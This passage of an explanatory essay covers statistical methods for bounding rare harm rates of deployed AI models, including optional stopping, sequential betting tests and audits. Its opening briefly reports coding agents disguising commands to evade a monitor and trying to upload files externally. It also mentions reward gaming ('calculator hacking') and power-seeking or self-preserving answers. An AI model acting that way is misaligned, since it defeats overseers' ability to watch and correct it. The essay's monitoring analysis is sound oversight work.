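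A record without failures limits the plausible harm rate only for the traffic that was monitored. OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from bespoke or local set-ups. If the same share applied to trajectories, about 30,000 would have gone unexamined alongside the 30 million that were monitored. If all 30,000 were harmful, the overall rate would be about 0.1%, which is 10,000 times the bound for the monitored part. That is not a realistic estimate, but it shows that monitoring the last 0.1% could reduce uncertainty about the overall rate more than millions of further clean trajectories from the part already monitored.

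The number also covers only internal coding. It doesn't measure the harm rate for ChatGPT users, for business customers who build on OpenAI's models, or for training runs and evaluations, such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Even within internal coding, the record is clean only in the highest-severity category. The monitor did find agents disguising commands to get past monitoring and trying to upload files to the public internet. The record is strong evidence that blatant, highest-severity misbehaviour was rare in OpenAI's internal coding work, but it would be a poor reason to reduce monitoring anywhere else.

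### Forecasting harms that have not yet appeared

The rule of three considers only whether each interaction was harmful. Two models may both have clean records even though one came close to giving a harmful answer many times. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to also use how close each interaction came to harm.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. It can be estimated by asking the same query many times or, for a specific harmful sentence, by reading off the probability that the model assigns to its words. The paper then examines how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Suppose that the most dangerous 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10⁴, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least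 1 in 10³. Making the group ten times smaller has reduced the exponent from 4 to 3, or to three-quarters of its value. If the pattern holds, the exponent will be 2.25 for the most dangerous 0.01% and about 1.7 for the most dangerous 0.001%. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore produce the harmful answer about one time in fifty, although the developer tested only 1,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts that for many distributions, if you plot the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score against that score, the highest scores fall along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to higher scores.

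They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 100,000 generated queries per substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. A minority of forecasts must have missed by far more, though mostly for probabilities so low that even a large relative error was small in absolute terms. The forecast was too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. In a separate test, the method predicted fairly well how often system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

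Jones and colleagues suggest also using the method during deployment, to forecast how much longer a model can run at low risk. That would give a developer a better basis for reducing monitoring than a count of failures alone, because it would distinguish a clean record with rising near misses from one without them. But they never forecast beyond a thousand times the size of the test set, and their largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries. They also assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries.

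A test set can miss the prompts that matter most even when it comes from the same distribution as deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous kind of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the test results would then be based only on the other prompts and may badly underestimate the risk.

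Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates in practice. They applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. An offensive first word is a mild harm, but it is a serious concern that the forecast underestimated the risk every time. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare failures follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. Applying this to a model already in use would mean changing the model, which would make its existing record less relevant.

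Other methods estimate rare probabilities without extrapolating. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling, in which developers create a less safe version of the model, collect its harmful answers, and reweight them to calculate how often the original would give them. This gives the risk for a chosen query, so the developer must still know which queries users will send. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten leads to a long answer, and one in ten of those leads to a very long one, the chance of a very long answer is one in a hundred. Adding steps lets them estimate much rarer events. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they drew their prompts from an artificial distribution and warn against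 reading the results as rates in deployment.

OpenAI has tried the more direct approach of replaying real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, which was 21 times as common as predicted. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and the main study excluded business customers, OpenAI's staff and the coding product Codex. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the same bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations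 without a failure. At that rate, misbehaviour would occur about 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

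## Why is it risky to keep checking and stop once the results look good?

The bounds for a clean record hold only if the developer chose the number of interactions before seeing any results. In practice, a developer watches the results arrive and can use them to decide when to stop, which statisticians call optional stopping. Each check gives an unsafe model another chance to pass, so a test with a nominal error rate of 5% can pass an unsafe model much more than 5% of the time.

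### Three chances to pass a 5% test

Suppose that the tolerated rate is 1% and the model's true harm rate is exactly 1%, so that any all-clear is false. A developer could use any of these three tests, counting each harmful interaction as a failure:

- 299 interactions with no failure
- 473 interactions with at most one failure
- 628 interactions with at most two failures

Each test, used alone, gives a false all-clear just under 5% of the time. But suppose the developer starts with the first test, continues to 473 interactions if the model fails, and to 628 if it fails again. This seems reasonable, because each step adds evidence and applies a valid test.

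We can find the true error rate by dividing the record into the first 299 interactions, the next 174 and the last 155, and listing every way to get an all-clear. To pass only at the second attempt, a record must have exactly one failure in the first stretch (probability 15.0%) and none in the second (0.99¹⁷⁴, or 17.4%), which gives a combined probability of 2.6%. To pass only at the third attempt, it must have exactly two failures by interaction 473, at least one of them in the first stretch, and none after that.

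| Failures in 1–299 | Failures in 300–473 | Failures in 474–628 | All-clear after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any number | any number | 299 | 4.95% |
| 1 | 0 | any number | 473 | 2.60% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 628 | 0.83% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 628 | 0.96% |

The chance of a false all-clear is 5.0% with one attempt, 7.6% with two and 9.3% with three. Three attempts carry less than three times the risk of one (15%) because the tests share data, and about half of the records that pass the second test have already passed the first. A fourth attempt, at 773 interactions with at most three failures, would raise the chance to 10.7%.

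The extra attempts also help good models, which is why they are tempting:

| True harm rate | All-clear with one attempt | With up to two | With up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 55% | 78% | 89% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 7.6% | 9.3% |
| 2% | 0.24% | 0.28% | 0.29% |

Second and third attempts barely raise the chance of wrongly passing a model with twice the tolerated rate. They mainly raise it for models close to the limit, and a developer can't know in advance whether its model is one of them.

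A developer can read the results every day and keep its 5% error rate, as long as it has committed to decide at interaction 628. Withdrawing a model early because of bad results doesn't raise the risk of a false all-clear either. The error rate rises only if the developer keeps monitoring after bad results and stops after good ones.

### From ten looks to an unlimited number

Medical statisticians studied this problem decades ago, because a trial's results arrive patient by patient and doctors want to know early whether a treatment works. The null hypothesis is usually that the treatment has no effect, so the error that repeated checking makes more likely is a false claim of benefit. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, asked whether the increase in this error becomes noticeable only after a very large number of tests.

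Repeated checks quickly raise the chance of a false positive. According to Gluud and Thorlund's 2025 history in the James Lind Library, a table McPherson published for doctors in 1974 shows that ten looks at the 5% level raise the false positive rate to nearly 20%. To keep the total at 5%, each of the ten tests has to use a threshold of 1.07%. Five evenly spaced looks give a rate of about 14%. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, gives 19% for five looks, but that is the figure for ten. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 trials of a treatment with no effect, testing after every ten people per group. They found false positives in 19.5% of trials after ten looks and 37.6% after a hundred.

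How much repeated checking raises the false positive rate depends on the kind of data. The blog Statistics in Seattle (2014) re-created the 1969 table for coin tosses by simulation, testing a fair coin for fairness after every toss. The test wrongly rejected fairness in about 17% of runs by the 50th toss, 23% by the 100th and 26% by the 150th. These figures are lower partly because the test cannot reject fairness before the sixth toss, and because the number of heads is always a whole number, which usually keeps each test's error rate below 5%.

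If the developer keeps checking indefinitely, the error becomes certain. Suppose the developer checks at 10,000 interactions, then at a million, then at 100 million, and so on. At each new check, the earlier data make up only 1% of the record and hardly affect the result, so each check has a nearly independent 5% chance of error. The chance of avoiding an error through *k* such checks is about 0.95^*k*, which falls towards zero as *k* grows.

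A 5% test rejects when the gap between the observed and expected number of failures exceeds a fixed multiple of its standard error (about 1.64 for a one-sided test). The law of the iterated logarithm implies that, in an endless record, chance alone repeatedly pushes this gap up to roughly √(2 ln ln *n*) standard errors after *n* interactions. This bound grows slowly, from 2.3 at a million interactions to 2.5 at a billion, but it has no limit, so the gap eventually exceeds any fixed multiple.

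This certainty holds when observations are independent and the true rate is exactly at the limit. If the true rate is 2%, the excess of failures grows in proportion to *n*, while chance fluctuations grow only with √*n*. The excess soon becomes too large for fluctuations to reverse, so the total chance of a false all-clear stays small however often the developer checks.

### Patches, metrics and quiet periods

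A developer can make the same error without running a test twice on the same data. Suppose it finds a failure, patches the model, and runs the 299-interaction test again on fresh interactions, repeating this until a version passes. If the patches do nothing and the failure rate stays at 1%, the chance of a false all-clear is 14% after three versions, 22% after five and 40% after ten. Three fresh tests are more likely to give a false all-clear than the three cumulative ones (14% against 9.3%) because the developer discards the earlier failures each time.

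A patch that works justifies starting the test over, since the old failures belong to a different model. But a pass alone doesn't show whether the patch worked or the developer was lucky. If the developer reuses the same prompts, a pass is weak evidence, because fixing only the model's responses to the three prompts that failed can produce a perfect score without changing the harm rate on all other prompts.

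Choosing among several metrics has a similar effect. When Patra and Jha simulated trials with 20 independent outcomes and no real effect on any of them, at least one outcome looked significant 64% of the time. An AI developer might have several definitions of harm, classifiers and customer groups, and report whichever gives the best result. With five independent measures, if the true value of each were exactly at the limit, at least one would pass about 23% of the time. Measures taken from the same conversations overlap, so the real figure would usually be lower. If the developer instead requires every measure to pass, adding measures makes a false all-clear less likely.

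The worst form of this practice is to end the review at a quiet moment, for example when the developer has seen 299 clean interactions in a row. A model with a harm rate of 1% will produce such a run after about 1,900 interactions on average. A model with a rate of 2% needs about 21,000, which a popular service can handle in minutes. This rule eventually passes any model that is sometimes harmless, including models far above the limit. Few developers would adopt it openly, but they come close to it if they continue a review "until things settle down", or report no incidents in the past month when there were several before that.

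### Medical trials that stopped early

Optional stopping also distorts the estimated harm rate. In the three-attempt example, every false all-clear comes with an observed harm rate of 0%, 0.21% or 0.32%, although the true rate is 1%. A stricter threshold would make false all-clears rarer, but the estimates in the remaining ones would still be too low.

The best real-world evidence of this risk comes from medicine. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early because a treatment seemed to work with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but had not stopped early. It used the relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. So if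 the other trials found that a treatment cut risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically find a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit.

The difference was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference. This is expected, because such rules limit the chance of a false claim of benefit, not the size of the estimate. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005), an earlier review of 143 stopped trials, found a median of only 66 events.

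Several statisticians rejected the comparison in letters to the journal *JAMA*. Berry, Carlin and Connor pointed out that a trial's own results determine which group it falls into. They compared this to moving the patients who did well into the treatment group and then announcing that the treatment works. Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that bias is a property of a procedure, not of a subset of its results. Trials that happen to overestimate the benefit tend to stop early, while those that underestimate it tend to continue, so the average over all of them is nearly right. On this view, leaving the stopped trials out of a pooled analysis would cause serious bias. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that a stopped trial tends to overstate the effect, but said that statistical corrections exist and that the overstatement is a poor reason to keep patients on a worse treatment.

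Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that their second comparison, between the stopped trials and all trials (including the stopped ones), still gave a ratio of 0.85. They suggested that the true value might lie between the two figures.

Simulation avoids the problem of how to group trials, because the true effect is known. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with a single interim analysis and a strict threshold for stopping. In the trials that stopped early, the true reduction in risk was roughly two-thirds of the observed one, and fewer than 1% stopped in favour of a treatment that was actually harmful. The critics are also right about the average across all trials. According to *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, Schou and Marschner calculated that trials with one interim analysis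 halfway underestimate the effect by about 10–20% if they reach their planned end, and that pooling them with the stopped trials gives an "essentially unbiased" result.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A medical researcher can average a stopped trial with others, as Goodman and colleagues recommend. A developer that stops monitoring has only one record and collects no more data that could correct its estimate. The overstatement found in individual stopped trials is therefore the relevant result for AI monitoring, although its size will differ from that in medicine.

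### Why many Bayesians ignore the stopping rule

Many Bayesian statisticians think that how often someone checks the data should not affect how they interpret it. Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963) wrote in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* that "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation". They considered it entirely proper to collect data until one has proved a point or run out of money.

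Their reasoning is easy to follow with the developer's record of two failures in 628 interactions. If the harm rate is *p*, any particular sequence with two failures has probability *p*²(1 − *p*)⁶²⁶. A developer that planned 628 interactions from the start could have seen the two failures in 196,878 different positions. A developer that made three attempts would have reached interaction 628 with two failures in only 96,577 of those cases, because it would have stopped earlier in the rest. The probability of the result is thus

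196,878 × *p*²(1 − *p*)⁶²⁶ or 96,577 × *p*²(1 − *p*)⁶²⁶

Bayes' theorem compares these probabilities across values of *p*. The multiplier is the same for every *p*, so it cancels, and both developers should end up with the same beliefs about the harm rate.

With a uniform prior, each of the three passing results gives about a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. If models really came from that prior, this probability would be correct whether the developer allowed one attempt or three, and about 5% of the models that passed would have a rate of 1% or more. The 9.3% is how often a model with a rate of exactly 1% will pass. A regulator that wants protection against the worst case will care about the 9.3%. The statistician Peter Armitage made a similar objection in a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). He agreed that Bayesian conclusions do not depend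 on the stopping rule, but he counted this against Bayesian methods.

### When the Bayesian reply fails

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept the argument for people who truly believe their prior, to the point of being willing to bet on it. Most Bayesians in practice use a default prior, chosen for convenience or for its mathematical properties. One popular default, the standard Cauchy distribution, would imply a chance of more than one in twenty that a new fertiliser adds six metres or more to the height of a corn plant.

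De Heide and Grünwald ran thousands of simulated experiments to test the effect of a mismatch. When they drew the true effects from the prior, the stated odds were accurate even with optional stopping, as earlier work had found. They then fixed the effect at one plausible value, with wheat growing to 130 centimetres instead of the previous 100. With a fixed sample size, the stated odds were slightly inaccurate. When they stopped as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1, or after 25 observations if that never happened, the stated odds were on average well above the true odds.

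The same thing can happen with harm rates. Suppose half of all models have a harm rate of 0.2% and half have a rate of exactly 1%. A developer with a uniform prior will report about 95% confidence whenever a model passes. But 8% of the models that pass at the first attempt have the 1% rate, as do 10% of those that pass only at the second and 14% of those that pass only at the third. A developer whose prior matched the real mix would have reported 92%, 90% and 86% confidence at these three points, so it would not have stopped at any of them if it required 95%.

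Some default priors also depend on the stopping rule. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for an unknown proportion such as a harm rate, has one form when the sample size is fixed and another when data collection ends after a set number of failures. Someone who uses it must know the stopping rule to choose the right form, so they can hardly claim that the rule is irrelevant.

A Bayesian method can sometimes also control the worst-case error rate. De Heide and Grünwald explain that this works if the null hypothesis is a single, fully specified possibility, such as "the harm rate is exactly 1%". The Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than the other. If such a null is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the results are checked. E-values extend this property to more complicated hypotheses.

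The developer's null hypothesis is complicated because it includes every harm rate from 1% to 100%. Suppose the developer gives "below 1%" and "1% or more" equal probability, and spreads each probability evenly over the rates in that range. Most models with a rate of 1% or more would then fail almost immediately, so the Bayes factor in favour of safety passes 20 after only 18 clean interactions. A model with a harm rate of exactly 1% has an 83% chance of completing 18 interactions without a failure.

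## How can a test stay valid whenever it is stopped?

A developer that wants to check its record after every interaction needs a test whose 5% error limit covers all the checks together. The best known of these tests is the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. His companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), presents the test as a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide what to do.

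### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The test compares two specific hypotheses, such as "the harm rate is 1%" and "the harm rate is 0.5%" for a developer who tolerates a rate of 1%. After each interaction, the developer calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record so far if the rate is 0.5%, divided by its probability if the rate is 1%. A harmless interaction multiplies the ratio by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.00505. A harmful one multiplies it by 0.005/0.01, which halves it.

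The developer also chooses α, the chance of passing a model whose failure rate is 1%, and β, the chance of rejecting a model whose failure rate is 0.5%. The model passes when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, and the developer rejects it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). With α at 5% and β at 10%, these thresholds are 18 and 0.105. With no failures, the ratio reaches 18 after 574 interactions, while four failures among the first 100 push it below 0.105.

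With exactly the right thresholds, no other test with the same two risks needs fewer interactions on average. But the exact thresholds have no simple formula (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024, *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*). The usual thresholds above are approximations and don't strictly guarantee either risk, because the ratio moves in jumps and usually passes a threshold instead of landing on it. In this example, the chance of a false all-clear can be slightly above 5%, but never above 1 in 18 (about 5.6%).

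A more serious problem for monitoring is that Wald's risks assume the developer continues until the ratio reaches one of the thresholds and then stops. A developer that keeps monitoring after the ratio has fallen to 0.105, hoping for a recovery, has broken that rule. Setting β to zero solves both problems. The lower threshold disappears, the upper one becomes 1/α, or 20, and the 5% limit becomes strict. The test then either gives the all-clear or continues, and never permanently rejects a model.

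### A bet against "the harm rate is at least 1%"

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains such tests through gambling. A gambler who doubts that the harm rate is as high as 1% starts with $1 and spends all their money on tickets before each interaction. A $1 ticket pays $1.00505 if the interaction is clean and $0.50 if it is harmful.

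If the harm rate is exactly 1%, a ticket pays 0.99 × 1.00505 + 0.01 × 0.50 on average, which is $1. At a rate of 2%, it pays 99.5 cents. The gambler therefore cannot expect to make money if the harm rate is at or above the 1% limit, but can if it is below. The stake equals Wald's likelihood ratio, and a large stake is evidence that the model is within the limit.

Jean Ville showed in 1939 how far luck can carry the gambler. By Ville's inequality, if the harm rate is at least 1%, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. The proof takes four steps:

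1. Whatever has happened so far, the next ticket pays on average no more than it costs. The average stake after any number of rounds is therefore at most $1.
2. Stopping does not change this. For a gambler who stops, it is as if every later ticket paid back exactly its price.
3. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20 or after *n* rounds, whichever comes first, and call the chance of reaching $20 π. The average final stake is at least 20π, because the stake is never negative in the other cases. Since that average is at most 1, π is at most 1/20.
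4. The argument works for every *n*, so the limit holds however long the gambler plays.

The developer doesn't have to say in advance when it will stop, because the 5% covers every moment at once.

An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data whose average is at most 1 under every possibility that the null hypothesis allows. An e-process is a series of numbers, updated as data arrive, whose latest value is an e-value no matter when one stops. The gambler's stake is an e-process for the hypothesis that the rate is 1% or more.

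The Bayes factor that passed 20 after only 18 clean interactions fails the "every possibility" requirement because it averaged over all harm rates from 1% to 100%. The gambler's tickets have to be fair even when the harm rate is exactly 1%, so 18 clean interactions raise the stake only to $1.09.

A developer may have to stop before the stake reaches 20, for instance because its budget runs out when the stake is 12. It then has some evidence that the model is safe, but not enough to pass it at the 5% level. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) offers a way to use this evidence in a random draw. With a stake of 12, the model would pass with probability 12/20, or 60%, and the overall error rate would still be at most 5%. However, few regulators would accept a safety decision that depended on chance.

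### What 595 clean interactions buy

The stake reaches 20 after 595 clean interactions, since ln 20 divided by ln 1.00505 is 594.7. Each failure halves the stake, and making up the loss takes about 138 more clean interactions. The fixed test needs 299, so the developer has to collect about twice as much data even if the model never fails.

| True harm rate | Fixed test of 299 gives the all-clear | Betting test ever gives the all-clear | Average interactions until the all-clear |
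|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 55% | 100% | 820 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 100% | 1,940 |
| 0.8% | 9% | 40% | – |
| 1% (the tolerated rate) | 5.0% | 5.0% | – |
| 2% | 0.24% | 0.0015% | – |

The betting test needs more data, but it stays valid if the developer keeps testing a model that has not yet passed. Nearly half of all models with a rate of 0.2% fail the fixed test, and the developer then has no valid way to continue. With the betting test, the developer can continue, and every such model eventually passes. A model at twice the limit is also far less likely to pass the betting test than the fixed one.

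The test's weakness is that it never passes most models with a failure rate of 0.8%, even though they are within the limit, as the row for 0.8% shows. This happens because the gambler breaks even at about one failure in 139 interactions, a rate of 0.72%, and the stake tends to shrink at higher rates.

### How the choice of bet matters

The developer can bet on any rate *q* below 1%. A clean interaction then multiplies the stake by (1 − *q*)/0.99, and a failure multiplies it by *q*/0.01. Every choice of *q* keeps the 5% guarantee, but some choices need much more data than others.

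| Bet on a rate of | Clean interactions needed | Extra for each failure | Average if the true rate is 0.2% | Average if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | a failure ends the test | 45% never pass | 78% never pass |
| 0.1% | 332 | 254 | 680 | about half never pass |
| 0.5% | 595 | 138 | 820 | 1,940 |
| 0.8% | 1,485 | 111 | 1,910 | 3,360 |

The bet on 0% is the fixed test in another form. It pays the most for a clean interaction, but a single failure permanently reduces the stake to zero. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it.

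The average logarithm of the stake grows fastest if the gambler bets on the true rate. A developer that knew its model's rate was 0.2% would bet on 0.2% and need about 620 interactions on average, but it would hardly need a test. A developer that doesn't know the rate can split the stake. With 50 cents on a rate of 0.1% and 50 cents on 0.5%, the total reaches $20 after 387 clean interactions. If failures wipe out most of the 0.1% bet, the 0.5% bet has to reach $20 alone. That takes one more doubling, or about 138 more clean interactions, than if the whole dollar had been on 0.5%. Ramdas and colleagues show that any such mixture is valid if the gambler fixes the shares before seeing the data. The test is not valid if the gambler waits to see which bet did best and then counts only that one.

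The same betting gives a running upper bound on the harm rate. Each candidate rate *r* has its own imaginary gambler, who bets on *r*/2 against "the rate is at least *r*". The bound is the lowest candidate rate whose gambler's stake has reached 20. The gambler for the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so with at least 95% probability the true rate stays at or below the bound at every sample size. A series of intervals with this property is called a confidence sequence.

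After *n* clean interactions, these bets give a bound of about 6/*n*, twice the 3/*n* that the rule of three gives. Each failure adds about 1.4/*n* to the bound, so if failures continue at a steady rate, the bound levels off almost 40% above that rate. Mixing several bets for each candidate brings the bound closer to the true rate as the record grows.

### Planned looks at the data

A developer that can plan its checks needs less data. In a group-sequential design, it sets a limited number of looks in advance and makes the threshold at each look strict enough to keep the total error at 5%. Medical statisticians developed three well-known versions:

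- Stuart Pocock's design of 1977 uses the same threshold at every look. With five looks and a two-sided test, it is about 1.6%.
- Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's design of 1979 is extremely strict at first and relaxes later. With five looks, the thresholds go from 0.0005% to 4.1%. A trial stops early only on overwhelming evidence, and the last look is almost as powerful as a single test.
- Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed in 1983 that the number and timing of the looks can stay open. Investigators treat the 5% as a budget and decide beforehand how much of it they may have spent by the time they have a given share of the planned data. They must not let the results decide when they look.

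A version for the harm rate is easy to construct. The developer checks after 370, 550 and 720 interactions, and gives the all-clear if it has found no failures by the first check, at most one by the second or at most two by the third. A model with a harm rate of exactly 1% has a 4.9% chance of getting the all-clear at any of these checks, compared with 9.3% for the three uncorrected attempts at 299, 473 and 628 interactions.

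| Failures found | Uncorrected attempts | Planned looks | Betting on 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all-clear at 299 | all-clear at 370 | all-clear at 595 |
| 1 | 473 | 550 | 734 |
| 2 | 628 | 720 | 872 |
| 3 | none | none | 1,011 |
| Chance of a false all-clear at a rate of 1% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

The planned design needs fewer interactions in every row where it can give the all-clear, and it passes 85% of models with a failure rate of 0.2%. But it ends at 720 interactions. A developer that has found three failures by then must accept that the test has failed, because another attempt would exceed the error budget.

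Technology companies disagree about which approach is better. Spotify uses group-sequential tests, and its *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* says the choice should depend on whether data arrive in batches or as a stream, and on whether one can estimate the maximum sample size. Lindon, a statistician at Netflix, argues in *ERCIM News* that tests valid at every moment are clearly better for software releases, where the data arrive in real time. A deployed AI model falls between the two cases because its traffic is a stream, but human reviewers usually deliver their verdicts in batches. Planned looks suit a one-off review with a fixed budget, and betting suits open-ended monitoring.

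### Netflix's software releases

Netflix tests a new version of its software by giving it to a small random group of users while a control group keeps the old one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers kept re-running tests designed for a single use. The paper simulated 100 comparisons of two identical versions, checking after every pair of observations up to 5,000 per group. At the 5% level, two standard tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, while the sequential test raised none. The sequential test's 5% limit applies to the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the test runs, so the chance within the first 5,000 pairs can be lower.

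In one Netflix release, the sequential test took about 65 seconds to detect longer waits before videos started. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a fall in successful starts. The old approach would have taken 30 minutes or more. The test was this fast because Netflix has a huge volume of data, even though the method itself is less precise than a fixed test. By Lindon and colleagues' formulas, its 95% confidence band at 10,000 observations is about twice as wide as the fixed test's, so it needs about four times as much data for the same precision.

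Netflix's null hypothesis is that the new version is no worse, so the guarantee limits false alarms. A second stopping rule is more useful to an AI developer who wants an all-clear. It ends the test when the confidence sequence shows that any difference is smaller than a tolerance chosen beforehand. Without this rule, a test of two identical versions would usually run forever.

### Benchmarks and audits of AI systems

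*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's design to benchmark scores. It used existing results for 206 models that process images and text, starting with 600 questions and adding 100 at a time. Stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the questions. In a comparison of 1,000 pairs of leading models, the sequential test separated 76% of the pairs, against 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. This comparison favors the sequential test because it could use up to the full 14,400 questions for a close pair. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, also notes that close models may need almost the whole benchmark.

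The method would be a poor choice for rare harms because it assumes that the test statistic roughly follows a normal distribution. That assumption is reasonable for scores in the middle of the scale, but when a record has no failures, the estimated variance is zero and the formula would give an interval of zero width. The betting test and the 370–550–720 design avoid this problem by using exact probabilities.

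*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an auditor looks for weaknesses by choosing each case based on earlier results, instead of sampling at random. The auditor bets that the system performs below a threshold in some subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases. If the stake reaches 20, the auditor has shown that the system has a weak spot. In simulations, an auditor who already knew the weak spot needed only 15 to 25 cases.

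Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The auditing program learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. Gaps this large explain the small samples. If the threshold is 83% agreement and the auditor correctly bets that the true rate is 58%, the stake reaches 20 after about 20 cases on average. Telling a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1% takes about a hundred times as many cases.

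Passing such an audit is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues treat a pass as evidence against a second hypothesis, that this auditor's strategy will find a weak spot within a set budget of cases. They prove that no valid test can do better than chance at rejecting it before the budget is used up, because the auditor might still improve. In their simulations, weak auditors often passed systems that had a weak spot. Those results were correct for the audits but would be misleading as claims about the systems. Like a prepared test, the audit also can't be used to estimate the harm rate in ordinary use.

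The closest match to an all-clear comes from medicine. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes that a drug regulator multiply the e-values from successive trials and approve the drug once the running product passes a preset threshold. The regulator's error limit holds even though the company chooses the size of each trial and may give up at any point. For a tolerated harm rate of 1%, the paper's e-value is a bet that the true rate is 0.37%, and passing the threshold would take 473 interactions, all without harm.

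### What exactly the guarantee covers

If every interaction has at least a 1% chance of harm, given everything that came before it, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the bet stays the same throughout, the harm rate can rise and fall, even below 1%, and there is still at most a 5% chance that the stake ever reaches 20 while the average rate over the record so far is 1% or more.

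To see why, we can write the multiplier as 1 + *b*(0.01 − *x*), where *b* is about 0.505 and *x* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the chance of harm is *p*, the multiplier's average is 1 + *b*(0.01 − *p*), which is at most e^(*b*(0.01 − *p*)). Dividing each multiplier by this exponential gives a new stake that cannot grow on average, so Ville's inequality applies to it. Whenever the average *p* so far is at least 1%, the product of the exponentials is at most 1, so the original stake is no larger than the new one.

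The all-clear therefore supports only the past-rate claim, and only on average. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a tool for tracking deployed AI systems, warns that after a long stable record, a recent change barely moves such an average.

The guarantee also depends on how the developer collects and uses the data:

- **Repeated users.** In the earlier example with thirty interactions per user, 595 interactions cover only 20 users, and the chance that none of them is affected is 82%. Betting once per user restores the 5% limit.
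- **Missed harms.** If recall is 50%, the developer has to bet against a flagged rate of 0.5% instead of 1%. A bet on half that rate needs about 1,190 clean interactions.
- **Late verdicts.** If reviewers clear harmless interactions at once but hold suspicious ones back for a second opinion, the stake can reach 20 before the failures arrive. The developer should enter interactions in the order in which it sampled them.
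- **Fresh starts.** A developer that abandons a shrunken stake and begins again with a new dollar gets another 5% chance of a false all-clear, just as it would by repeating a fixed test.
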